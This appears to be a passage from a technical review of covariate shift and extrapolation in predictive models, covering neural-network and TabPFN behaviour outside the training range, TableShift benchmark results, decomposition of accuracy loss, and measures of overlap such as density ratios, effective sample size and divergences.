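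### Drift towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data, which seems to contradict the linear growth of ReLU networks. The constant was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For squared error, that guess is the average training outcome, and for classification it is the share of each class in the training data. In the running example that guess would be 3, whereas a ReLU network predicts about 21.

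The study covered eight datasets of images and text, with shifts such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. The researchers trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, and transformers, using three measures of error. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The classifier's average score is 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if it separates them perfectly. The networks' predictions were closer to the best constant when the score was higher. Some networks also predicted a variance, which increased with unfamiliarity, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors, and the researchers cannot fully explain when the drift occurs.

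Researchers have found a probable reason why a neural network's predictions move toward a constant on unfamiliar inputs. The weights of a trained layer respond mainly to the few directions in which the training cases vary. Unfamiliar inputs overlap less with those directions, so their signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds, which together produce roughly the best constant guess.

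The two results concern different ways of being far from the training data. Xu and colleagues let the input grow without limit along a ray. Kang and colleagues tested networks on images with unfamiliar patterns, without making the input values ever larger, and their theoretical analysis limits the size of the input. Both effects can occur in the same network. If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so a pattern that produces a small output will produce a large one when scaled up enough.

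The networks also differ. Rocha and colleagues note that a classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1 and that normalisation limits the values inside a network. Ziomek and colleagues add that with very many inputs, training cases tend to be nearly at right angles to one another, so the condition under which they proved unlimited growth is unlikely to hold. Predictions are therefore more likely to grow linearly in a regression with a few numerical predictors and no normalisation, and more likely to drift towards a constant for images and text. Rocha and colleagues consider the drift more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible average value than an extreme one.

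### Prior-fitted networks

For tabular data, analysts increasingly use prior-fitted networks, which do not need training on each new dataset. The best known is TabPFN, a transformer that its developers pretrained on about 130 million synthetic datasets. Zhang and colleagues explain that each dataset came from a randomly drawn causal model in which neural networks or decision trees linked the variables. The developers split each dataset into a context, which included the outcomes, and queries, whose outcomes the network had to predict. They adjusted the weights so that the network assigned higher probability to the queries' true outcomes.

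An analyst gives TabPFN the real training data as context and the new cases as queries. McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, notes that "fitting" the model only stores the training data. The weights stay fixed, and the network uses attention to compare each new case with the stored ones, giving more weight to those that match it best.

The output approximates a Bayesian prediction,

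p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

where D is the context and θ is a possible process behind the data. The formula averages the predictions of all these processes, weighted by how probable each is given the context. The distribution of the new cases does not appear in it, so an exact calculation would not need to change under covariate shift. But the network has learned to approximate the formula only for queries that resemble the context, because both came from the same synthetic dataset. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, therefore describe these models as expecting, by design, that context and queries share a distribution. Training would rarely have included a context between −3 and 3 with a query at x = 5.

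When Zhang and colleagues gave TabPFN noisy values of x² between −1 and 1, its predictions outside that range stayed close to the last observed outcomes. In the running example, this would mean a prediction of about 9. Its 95% intervals were much wider than those of the Gaussian process and, with 31 training cases, contained 68% of the outcomes outside the range. *From Tables to Time* (2025), which adapts TabPFN to forecasting, reports the same difficulty with trends. Forecasts stay within or close to the range of past values, which the paper attributes to how the developers split the synthetic datasets.

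Nguyen and colleagues argue that when a query is far enough from the data, no stored case matches it much better than any other, so attention spreads evenly and a classifier gives every such query the same probabilities. The argument describes a limit and does not determine how far away a query must be for this to happen.

The choice of synthetic data also matters within the training range. Zhang and colleagues found that TabPFN did much worse than ordinary regression on a linear relation with 100 predictors, all with a coefficient of 1, and did not improve with more data. They suspect that such relations were rare in the synthetic datasets. Their tests used version 2, and the developers have since released versions 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Another variant, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, learned from synthetic data in which the causal model changes over time, but it still lost accuracy under shift in tests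 by Nguyen and colleagues.

### Assumptions that can justify extrapolation

An analyst who knows something about how the outcome arises can build that knowledge into the model. A formula is the strongest form of such knowledge. If physics implies that y = cx², only c has to be estimated, and a fit to 100 cases with noise of variance 1 gives a prediction at x = 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Flexible models can also use such knowledge, and Xu and colleagues recommend building known non-linear steps into a network's inputs or architecture. For instance, a ReLU network that receives x² as an input only has to learn a straight line. These predictions fail if the law changes outside the observed range. A spring stretches in proportion to the load only up to its elastic limit, and measurements below the limit do not show where it lies.

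A symmetry is a weaker assumption. If y is the same at x and −x, training data between 0 and 3 also determine the values between −3 and 0, but not the value at x = 5. More generally, Rocha and colleagues point out that a built-in symmetry helps only in the directions to which it applies, and only if the designer chose the right symmetry.

If the outcome never falls as x rises for positive x (monotonicity), its value at x = 5 must be at least 9, with no upper limit. If the slope also never decreases, the value must be at least 9 + 2 × 6 = 21, which is what the ReLU network predicts. These bounds are wrong if the relation changes direction, as when a drug helps more up to some dose and then becomes toxic.

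An additive model assumes that each predictor contributes separately, as in y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), so it can predict new combinations of familiar values. Suppose that y = x₁² + x₂² and that at least one predictor is zero in every training case. An additive model can learn both curves and correctly predict 18 at (3, 3), although no training case is nearby. Additivity doesn't help at x₁ = 5 if the training values of x₁ don't extend that far. The model also fails if the predictors interact. If the true relation also includes the term x₁x₂, the value at (3, 3) is 27, but that term is zero in every training case, so its coefficient can't be estimated from the data. In the Belgian example, additivity could support predictions for Walloon students with rare combinations of home language and school type, provided that the effect of one does not depend on the other.

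The last assumption concerns where the noise enters. Most regression models add it to the outcome, Y = g(X) + η. A pre-additive model adds it to the input, Y = g(X + η), as when people's true exposure to a pollutant varies around the recorded level. Engression, a method that estimates the whole distribution of Y given X, uses this structure to extrapolate. Suppose that g(x) = x², that no recorded input exceeds 3, and that η varies symmetrically between −2 and 2. Some cases recorded at x = 3 then have a true input close to 5, so their outcomes are close to g(5) = 25. This is also the median outcome at x = 5, because η is symmetric and g is increasing between 3 and 7. The data therefore determine that median, but they don't determine the mean outcome at x = 5, which depends on g up to 7.

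The gain is no larger than the range of the noise. An analyst can partly check the assumption of pre-additive noise within the data. Where g is increasing, pre-additive noise shifts the curve for a high percentile of the outcome sideways from the median curve, while ordinary additive noise shifts it upwards. But outcomes can also become more variable with increasing x for reasons unrelated to pre-additive noise. If that variation matches the pre-additive pattern within the training range, the model will fit well there but extrapolate wrongly.

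## How much accuracy is lost in real data, and how much of it comes from covariate shift?

Prior-fitted networks lost fairly little accuracy in recent tests on new populations. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) evaluated nine tabular foundation models, a class that includes TabPFN and similar pretrained networks. They used three tasks from TableShift, a 2023 benchmark that splits each dataset into a source and a target.

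In the voting task, the models predict whether a survey respondent votes in a US presidential election. The source is the rest of the country, and the target is the South. In the childhood lead task, they predict from questionnaire answers whether a child has a raised level of lead in the blood. The target is families with incomes up to 1.3 times the poverty line, and the source is families with higher incomes. In the HELOC task, which covers home equity loans, they predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The source is borrowers with a good credit-risk rating from an outside service, and the target is borrowers with a poor rating.

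Loza and colleagues scored the models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The gaps between source and target ranged from 0.003 to 0.060, and were largest for childhood lead and smallest for voting, a task too large for two of the models. Loza and colleagues conclude that every model loses accuracy under every shift, but they also report some negative gaps, where a few models did slightly better on the target.

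Gaps of this size are hard to distinguish from chance. The source test set for childhood lead has 1,476 children, of whom only about 43 have raised lead levels. With so few raised cases, a ROC-AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.06 is only one and a half standard errors. The standard error is similar for HELOC, which has 278 source test cases. Agreement between models adds little evidence, because they are all tested on the same cases and a sample that happened to be easy would raise all their source scores together.

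The HELOC data are split on a predictor, the credit-risk rating. Loza and colleagues classify the result as label shift because far more borrowers fall behind in the target, but that rate is higher because borrowers with poor ratings fall behind more often. If the model has the rating as an input, selecting borrowers by it leaves the distribution of Y given X unchanged. The split then produces an extreme covariate shift, since the two groups have no ratings in common. If the model does not receive the rating, the split also causes conditional shift, because borrowers who look alike on the other predictors then differ in risk.

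### Accuracy and the outcome rate

The original TableShift results look much worse. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no tasks. With the better of two boosted-tree models for each task, accuracy fell by 1.25 to 34.5 percentage points. The loss was smallest for predicting income in New England from data on other regions, and largest for predicting whether pupils at ten new schools would answer their next question correctly in an online tutoring program. No method removed the gaps between source and target accuracy, and the methods designed to resist distribution shift narrowed them mainly by being less accurate on the source data.

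Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a significant gap, so these figures do not describe a typical shift. When several ways of splitting a dataset seemed plausible, they chose the one with the largest gap. For example, splitting the sepsis data by hospital caused no loss, so they split it by length of stay instead.

Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, can also fall just because the outcome becomes more common. In the childhood lead task, 2.9% of source children and 8.0% of target children have raised lead levels, so a rule that always predicts "no" is right for 97.1% of the source and 92.0% of the target. All twelve models that Gardner and colleagues tried on this task matched the rule's accuracy in both samples. The table compares the rule with XGBoost on six of the tasks.

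| Task | Outcome rate, source | Outcome rate, target | Accuracy lost by always predicting "no" (points) | Accuracy lost by XGBoost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood lead | 2.9% | 8.0% | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Sepsis | 1.2% | 7.5% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Diabetes | 12.7% | 17.4% | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| HELOC | 25.5% | 56.9% | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Public health insurance | 22.4% | 63.6% | 41.2 | 14.4 |
| Income | 32.1% | 39.8% | 7.7 | 2.9 |

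In the first four tasks, XGBoost lost about as much accuracy as a rule that ignores the predictors. In the last two tasks, it had learned more and lost much less than the rule.

Gardner and colleagues found that source accuracy and the change in outcome rate together explain 99% of the variation in target accuracy. Either label shift or covariate shift could be the cause, because covariate shift also changes the outcome rate whenever the shifted covariates predict the outcome. They found no clear link between the losses and conditional shift, but their measure cannot detect a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. It compares only a neural network's representations of the inputs from the two populations, without using the outcomes.

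ROC-AUC avoids part of this problem. It depends only on how the model ranks cases, so it stays the same if the outcome becomes more common and nothing else changes. For the same reason, as Wan and colleagues point out, it does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. A model can keep its ROC-AUC in a new population and still underestimate every patient's risk.

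### Covariate shift imposed on real data

Researchers can isolate the effect of covariate shift by creating it within a single dataset. The online tutorial *Covariate shift* does this with the records of intensive-care patients, some of whom had sepsis. It draws 15,000 patients as the source sample, then 8,000 of the remaining patients as the target sample. Patients who spent longer in hospital before entering intensive care are more likely to be drawn for the source and less likely to be drawn for the target. A patient at the 10th percentile of this time has a weight of 0.01 in the source draw and 0.81 in the target draw, and the weights are reversed at the 90th percentile. Because selection depends only on this time, which is one of the predictors, the relation between the predictors and sepsis is the same in both samples.

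A logistic regression, which is linear in the predictors, had a ROC-AUC of 0.592 on source patients held out from training and 0.496 on the target, no better than random guessing. Gradient boosting, a flexible method based on trees, went from 0.601 to 0.576, a drop that the tutorial attributes to variation between runs. Gradient boosting was also better calibrated on average on the target. Both models predicted an average risk close to the observed sepsis rate of 4.0% on the source. On the target, where the rate was 5.0%, the logistic regression predicted 3.0% and gradient boosting 4.3%.

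The cause is the same misspecification as in the earlier example of a straight line fitted to x². Sepsis becomes less common as the wait gets shorter, but is common again among patients who enter intensive care immediately, probably because they are the most severely ill. The linear model extends the downward trend and predicts the lowest risk where the true risk is highest. Gradient boosting fitted the rise using the few immediate admissions in the source. However, both models rank patients poorly even on the source, so the example is better evidence of how covariate shift reduces accuracy than of how much accuracy is usually lost.

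Cai and colleagues created a more severe shift in US census data. They trained a model to predict employment using only people aged 25 or under, then applied it to people of all ages. Many in the younger group are easy to predict because they are still in education. Accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points when the model was applied to all ages.

### Splitting a loss into two parts

Outside such experiments, the covariates and their relation to the outcome usually both change. If outcomes are available for some target cases, an analyst can separate the two effects by estimating errors on the shared distribution of Cai and colleagues, introduced earlier. The steps are:

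1. Pool the covariates of the two samples, give each sample the same total weight, and train a classifier to estimate the overlap score.
2. Weight each source case by one minus its overlap score, and each target case by its overlap score. Both weighted samples now have the shared distribution of covariates.
3. Calculate the model's average error on the source, the weighted source, the weighted target and the target.

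The difference between the two weighted samples measures conditional shift, and the other two differences measure covariate shift.

In the running example with m = 2, the shared density is proportional to

exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / cosh(x − 1)

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. This density is centred at x = 1, halfway between the populations. Suppose again that Y = X² in the source and the model is the flat line at 1. Its mean squared error on the shared distribution is 3.5, between the 2 on the source and the 34 on a target with the same relation. The table splits the increase for this case and for two others in which the relation differs in the target.

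| Relation in the target | Source error | Source to shared (covariate) | On the shared distribution (conditional) | Shared to target (covariate) | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x², as in the source | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 30.5 | 34 |
| x² + 2 everywhere | 2 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 44.1 | 54 |
| x² up to x = 3, x² + 10 above it | 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 81.5 | 86.8 |

Raising the target outcomes by 2 everywhere adds 20 to the target error, but only 6.4 counts as conditional shift. The other 13.6 counts as covariate shift because the last step measures errors under the target's relation. If that step used the source's relation, it would give 30.5 again and the conditional part would be 20. Cai and colleagues describe this choice as somewhat arbitrary.

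The last row is more troubling because the relation differs only above x = 3, a range that contains 16% of the target but just 0.6% of the shared distribution. The change adds 52.8 to the target error, and the method attributes 51 of that to covariate shift. Target outcomes alone cannot correct this, since the source has hardly any cases above x = 3 from which to estimate the original relation. If the source and target do not overlap at all, there is no shared distribution and the split is undefined. A large loss of accuracy between the shared distribution and the target therefore means that the model does badly on unfamiliar cases, but does not establish whether their outcomes follow the same relation as in the source.

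### Which part is larger?

For the employment model trained only on people up to 25, Cai and colleagues attribute 17.2 points of the loss to the step from the shared distribution to the target, and almost none to conditional shift. This is correct because they created the shift by selecting on age. But conditional shift caused most of the loss when they moved a model from West Virginia to Maryland. That model lost 8.4 points, 6.3 from conditional shift and 2.1 from covariate shift, each with a standard error of about one point.

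Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of this model. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, which affects their employment, so people with the same values of the remaining predictors had different chances of having a job in Maryland than in the training data. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. A missing covariate can thus turn covariate shift into conditional shift.

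This seems to be common in census data. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, applied the method to 2,550 pairs of US states for each of three prediction tasks (income, recent moves and public health insurance). They conclude that the losses come mainly from conditional shift, but their graphs show only the 500 pairs per task with the largest conditional part, which exaggerates its share. They found that further training on 32 target cases with known outcomes tended to help most where conditional shift was strongest. On the insurance task, this raised the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, by 5.4 points in the 500 most affected pairs but by 1.2 points on average.

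Zeng and colleagues attribute the conditional shift between states to missing variables, which is plausible because the income task, for example, has only nine predictors. US states also have broadly similar populations, so covariate shift is likely to cause smaller losses between them than between, say, students and pensioners. The fact that conditional shift predominates between states is therefore weak evidence about populations that barely overlap.

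The share of the loss attributed to covariate shift also depends on which variables count as X. Cai and colleagues examined a neural network that identifies land use in satellite images, using the network's internal features as X. The network was trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. Its accuracy fell by 7.4 points, all due to covariate shift. They then examined a network whose training makes the features of old and new images hard to tell apart. The part due to covariate shift shrank to 1.7 points, but the part due to a changed relation between the features and land use grew from zero to 5.3, so the total loss was almost unchanged.

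### Differences between replication sites

Research on treatment effects provides evidence from a wider range of sites. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) analysed 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, drawn from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. For each pair of sites that tested the same hypothesis, they used the full data from one site but only the covariates from the other, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They adjusted the first site's estimated effect for the difference in covariates and calculated a 95% interval for the second site's estimate.

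If the covariates accounted for every difference between the populations, about 95% of these intervals should have contained the second site's estimate. The actual share was lower, and sometimes lower than without any adjustment. Adjustment did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the second site's result, and the intervals were calculated as if it had removed every difference between the populations.

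Jin and colleagues then put both kinds of shift on a comparable scale. They measured covariate shift as the typical difference between the sites' covariate means, in standard deviations. They measured conditional shift as the average difference that remained after adjustment, divided by the standard deviation of the variation that the covariates do not explain. In most pairs, conditional shift was no larger than covariate shift. It also tended to increase with covariate shift, so the observed differences between sites helped predict the size of the unobserved ones.

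An analyst can use this pattern to widen an interval. If the covariate means typically differ by 0.2 standard deviations and the unexplained variation has a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval extends 0.2 × 5 = 1 point on either side of the adjusted estimate. Such intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were much shorter than intervals based on a worst-case conditional shift.

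Jin and colleagues suggest that sites trying to follow the same protocol differ in many small, accidental ways, which affect measured and unmeasured characteristics about equally. The pattern could fail if sites differed by design. For example, if they recruited participants to match on age, gender and education, the measured covariate shift would be zero even if the participants differed greatly in other ways. In a third dataset, whose organisers deliberately chose diverse groups of participants, covariate shift still exceeded conditional shift in most pairs, but it was so much larger that the intervals were wider than necessary.

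The study concerns average effects in experiments and did not test models that predict individual outcomes. The same bound may not hold for such models, because their source and target samples often differ through deliberate selection, as when doctors refer patients to a sleep clinic.

### Does the best model on the source stay the best?

When analysts don't have target outcomes, they usually choose between models by their accuracy on the source. Across all tasks and methods in TableShift, source and target accuracy have a correlation of 0.81. Loza and colleagues likewise found that foundation models with a higher ROC-AUC on the source tended to have a higher ROC-AUC on the target.

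Part of the correlation between source and target accuracy in TableShift arises because some tasks are easier than others in both populations. For sepsis, most models were about 99% accurate on the source and 93% on the target, but for hospital readmission they were only about 65% and 60% accurate. This difference between tasks does not help anyone choose a model for either one. The four tasks that depart most from the overall trend have the largest changes in outcome rate.

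Within single tasks, the models that did best on the source sometimes, but not always, also did best on the target. CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, had the highest accuracy on both for public health insurance. On HELOC, eight of twelve models were right for 74.5% of the source and 43.1% of the target, while CatBoost was right for 72.7% of the source and 58.2% of the target. The foundation models had similar source scores on HELOC, between 0.70 and 0.74, and two versions of TabICL did best on the target despite middling source scores. In the sepsis tutorial, two models differed by 0.009 on the source and by 0.08 on the target.

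The covariance formula given earlier explains why the model with the lower source error usually has the lower target error, and why there are exceptions. Models that make large errors on the same cases have similar covariances between error and density ratio, so their order usually stays the same. The order can change if one model's errors are concentrated among cases that are common in the target. In the running example with Y = X², the line y = 1 + 0.5x has a source error of 2.25, slightly worse than the flat line's 2, but for m = 2 its target error is about 23, compared with 34 for the flat line.

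## How is the overlap between two samples measured?

Measuring overlap requires only covariates, so analysts can do it before any target outcomes exist. They usually compare the samples one variable at a time, then train a classifier to distinguish the samples using all the variables at once. They convert the classifier's scores into density ratios and use those to calculate an effective sample size.

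### One variable at a time

The *standardised mean difference* is the difference between the source and target means of a variable, divided by its standard deviation. In the running example it equals m. Tipton and Olsen (2022), in a guide to trials in schools, recommend reporting it for every variable that might change the effect of the programme. They also cite the statistician Donald Rubin's rule of thumb that regression can adjust for differences below 0.25 without a threat of extrapolation. In small samples, differences can exceed this limit by chance alone. In a random sample of 40 schools from a large population, about one variable in nine will have a difference above 0.25.

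Comparing means does not detect differences in spread. Suppose a variable is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in both populations, but has a standard deviation of 1 in the source and 2 in the target. The standardised mean difference is zero, yet 13% of the target lies more than 3 units from the mean, compared with 0.3% of the source. Comparing the samples' ranges would show the difference in spread, but a range depends only on the two most extreme cases. The share of target cases outside the source's 1st to 99th percentiles is a more stable measure.

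Even if the source and target samples match on each variable separately, the source may lack some combinations of values that occur in the target. For example, it could include students who speak another language at home and students in vocational schools, but no students in both groups.

### Telling source from target with a classifier

To compare all covariates jointly, an analyst pools the two samples, labels each case as source or target, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the covariates. Each case must be scored by a classifier that was not trained on it, which cross-validation ensures. The resulting overlap score, e(x), is the estimated probability that a case with covariates x came from the source sample.

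The classifier's ROC-AUC (AUC) measures how well it separates the two samples, from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (complete separation). In the running example, the best possible classifier has an AUC of 0.76 for m = 1, 0.92 for m = 2 and 0.98 for m = 3.

A real classifier may separate the samples less well than the best possible one, making them look more similar than they are. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, a logistic regression on x has an AUC of about 0.5. Very high and very low values of x are both more likely to come from the target sample, but the regression's score can only rise or only fall as x increases. Adding x² as a predictor raises the AUC to 0.70, the highest possible value for this example.

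Scoring the training cases has the opposite effect and inflates the AUC. Lu and Chen (2025), in *How to Measure the Generalizability of Clinical Trials*, simulated a population of patients with seven covariates and drew random trial samples from it, so the true AUC was 0.5. The average estimate was 0.66 for trials with 20 patients, 0.57 for 100 and 0.52 for 1,000. The estimates were probably too high because they scored the same patients they had used to fit the regression, which had adapted to chance differences between the samples. Scoring held-out patients would give an average AUC of about 0.5.

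Predictions can be accurate even when the AUC is high. In Belgium, a variable recording the language of the test would separate Flemish from Walloon students almost perfectly, whether or not it was related to financial literacy. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues therefore gave their classifier only covariates that help to predict the outcome. This is sensible if the omitted variables are irrelevant, but if one of them affects the outcome in a region that the source sample barely covers, the restricted classifier will not detect the poor overlap.

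The distribution of the scores is more informative than the AUC, particularly when examined separately for each sample. Source cases with scores near 1 have few counterparts in the target, so they are of little use for predicting it, but they do no harm. Target cases with scores near 0 have few counterparts in the source, so their predictions are probably extrapolations.

The scores of the Flemish students were bunched near 1, even with the restricted classifier. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues still consider the overlap reasonable, because students from the two regions were mixed on a two-dimensional map of the covariates. But compressing so many variables into two dimensions can hide gaps, so the scores of the Walloon students would be better evidence.

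### From scores to density ratios

In the pooled sample, the expected number of source cases near x is proportional to n_source p_source(x), and the number of target cases to n_target p_target(x). The odds that a case comes from the target, (1 − e)/e, are the ratio of these two numbers. Correcting for the sample sizes gives the density ratio:

w(x) = (1 − e(x)) / e(x) × n_source / n_target

Small errors in low scores have large effects on the density ratio w. The last factor is 1.43 for the Belgian samples, so a score of 0.51 instead of 0.50 changes w only from 1.43 to 1.37, while a score of 0.01 instead of 0.02 doubles w from 70 to 141.

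The scores therefore have to be well calibrated. The AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. For example, if m = 1 and an overfitted classifier doubles the true log-odds at every x, w becomes w². The cases keep the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.76, but the effective sample size, defined below, falls from 37% of the source sample to 1.8%. If the classifier instead halves the true log-odds, the effective sample size rises from 37% to 78%.

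Calibration is hardest to check at low scores, where it matters most. Among 1,000 held-out cases with a true score of 0.01, about ten should come from the source sample, but the count could easily be seven or thirteen by chance.

An analyst can also estimate w(x) without a classifier. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, analyse a least-squares method alongside the one based on logistic regression. It looks for the function f that minimises

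average of f² over the source − 2 × average of f over the target

This equals the average squared difference between f and w over the source, up to a constant, because averaging f over the target is the same as averaging w × f over the source. The method can therefore fit w directly without observing its values.

Both methods have difficulty where w becomes very large. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) first estimate a *relative density ratio*, which divides the target density by that of a mixture of the two populations. If the mixture contains equal parts of each, this ratio is 2w/(w + 1), which never exceeds 2. They then cap the estimate and convert it back into an ordinary density ratio. The cap prevents a few extreme estimates from dominating, but it also removes evidence of poor overlap, so an effective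 sample size calculated from capped ratios can look adequate even when the overlap is poor.

### Effective sample size

If an analyst weights each source case by its density ratio, the weighted sample represents the target. Cases with large weights then have more influence on any average, which makes the average less precise. The effective sample size expresses this loss:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n if all weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single case has nearly all the weight. Multiplying every weight by a constant does not change it. The formula applies to weighted averages and assumes that outcomes are about equally variable at all covariate values. A model that makes good use of distant cases, such as a correctly specified line, can predict much better than one would expect from n_eff.

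*The Generalizer* (Tipton, 2021), a workshop on planning school trials, gives an example with four types of school. The table shows three possible samples of 40 schools, with n_eff calculated from weights that make each type's share of the sample match its share of the population.

| | Urban | Rural | Suburban | Town | n_eff | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | 20% | 30% | 40% | 10% | | |
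| Close to the population | 7 | 14 | 13 | 6 | 38.3 | 1 |
| Two rural schools | 20 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 14.7 | 1 |
| No rural schools | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 37.7 | 0.7 |

In the second sample, each rural school has a weight of 6, and the 40 schools have an effective sample size (n_eff) of about 15. Tipton calculates that reweighting increases the standard error by about 2% for the first sample and 64% for the second, which agrees with these values of n_eff.

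The third sample has no rural schools, so reweighting cannot make it represent the population. Yet its n_eff is 37.7, almost as high as the first sample's, because the missing schools, which would have had the largest weights, add nothing to Σw². The gap does show in the mean weight, which should be 1 because the density ratio averages 1 over the source. Here it is 0.7, because 30% of the population has no counterpart in the sample.

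The same thing happens with a continuous variable, though it is harder to see. In the running example, half of the expected value of w² comes from source cases above x = 2m. For m = 1, the cutoff is 2, and a sample of 1,000 has about 23 cases above it. For m = 2, the cutoff is 4, and the expected number of cases above it is 0.03. For m = 3, the cutoff is 6, and the expected number is 0.000001.

We can see the effect on n_eff by placing 1,000 source cases at evenly spaced percentiles of the source distribution, which makes the sample as typical as possible, and using the exact density ratios.

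| | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × expected effective share | 368 | 18 | 0.12 |
| n_eff from the source cases | 382 | 48 | 9 |
| Estimate from 1,000 target cases | 369 | 19 | 0.17 |

For m = 3, the effective sample size estimated from the source cases is 9, but the correct figure is 0.12. The formula cannot give a figure that low, because its result is always at least 1. The mean weight of 0.75 is again a warning, as is the single case with 29% of the total weight. For m = 2, the estimated effective sample size is nearly three times too high, but the mean weight is 0.96, which few people would find alarming.

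The last row of the table uses target covariates. Averaging w² over the source is the same as averaging w over the target, so n_source divided by the mean density ratio of the target cases estimates the same quantity. This works better because cases with large density ratios are much more common in the target. However, it requires extrapolating w to points where the source has few or no cases, and the result there depends on the form of the classifier. A logistic regression can extrapolate correctly in the running example because log w is a straight line in x, but in real data log w may not have the form the classifier assumes.

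### Distances between distributions

Most distances in the literature are averages of some function of w over the source, so an analyst who has estimated density ratios can calculate them without comparing the covariates again. The table defines the common distances and gives their exact values for the running example.

| Measure | Definition | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible AUC | probability that w is higher for a random target case than for a random source case | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
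| Overlap coefficient | E_source[min(1, w)] | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Bhattacharyya coefficient | E_source[√w] | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | E_source[w log w] | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Chi-squared divergence | E_source[w²] − 1 | 1.7 | 54 | 8,102 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | log E_source[w²] | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | see below | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Expected effective share | 1 / E_source[w²] | 37% | 1.8% | 0.012% |

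The overlap coefficient is the area under the lower of the two density curves. Like the Bhattacharyya coefficient, it is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no common support. The Rényi divergence of order α is log E_source[w^α] / (α − 1), where w is the target density divided by the source density. It approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest value of w as α goes to infinity.

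The *maximum mean discrepancy* does not use w. It relies on a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two cases are, and its square is

average k within the source + average k within the target − 2 × average k between them

The values in the table use the kernel k = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). This discrepancy is easy to calculate because it does not require a density ratio, but with this kernel it cannot exceed 1.07. It rises by about a quarter between m = 2 and m = 3, while the effective share falls to less than a hundredth of its value at m = 2.

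Symmetric measures give the same value whichever population is the source, so they don't show whether the target lies inside the source or extends far beyond it. For the two populations with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the best possible AUC is 0.70, the overlap coefficient is 0.68 and the Bhattacharyya coefficient is 0.89 in both directions. But w never exceeds 2 and the effective share is 66% when the source is the wider population, whereas the chi-squared divergence is infinite and the effective share tends to zero as the sample grows when the source is the narrower one.

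The Bhattacharyya coefficient can be close to 1, its value for identical distributions, even when the source doesn't cover a small part of the target. If 95% of the target has the same distribution as the source and the other 5% lies outside the source's support, the coefficient is 0.97. In the same case, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the chi-squared divergence and the Rényi divergences of order 1 and above, all taken from target to source, are infinite.

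### Which distances limit the error?

By the covariance formula from earlier, the target error minus the source error is Cov_source(w, r), where r(x) is the model's expected error at x. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

|target error − source error| ≤ √(chi-squared divergence) × SD_source(r)

For the flat line fitted to Y = X², SD_source(r) is about 7.5, so the formula limits the gap to 9.8 for m = 1, 55 for m = 2 and 674 for m = 3. The actual gaps are 5, 32 and 117. The limit is loose, but it is finite and grows with the shift, unlike the limit based on the largest value of w. But an analyst has to estimate both factors from source cases, which may not include the region where w and the error are large.

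If the error at each x lies between 0 and 1, as the rate of wrong yes-or-no predictions does, the gap is at most one minus the overlap coefficient. Accuracy can therefore fall by at most 38 percentage points for m = 1 and 87 for m = 3. The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives a weaker limit for such errors, the square root of half the divergence. This is 50 points for m = 1 and 100 points for m = 2, which is no limit at all. The maximum mean discrepancy limits the gap only if r(x) is smooth in the sense defined by the kernel, which may not be true if the model's error rises abruptly outside its training data.

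Theorems about learning under covariate shift often depend on how quickly large density ratios become rare. Xu, Yu and Huang show that if the tail of w over the source falls at least exponentially, density ratios beyond a multiple of log n have a negligible effect on their error bound. A model trained only on source data then does nearly as well on the target as on the source, apart from the effect of the logarithm. In their example, w(x) = x is unbounded but harmless because x is exponentially distributed in the source. In the running example, the tail of w is heavier than exponential, even for m = 1. Liu and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the average of w^k over the source is finite for some power k above 2. This average determines the Rényi divergence of order k, and it is finite in the running example for every m.

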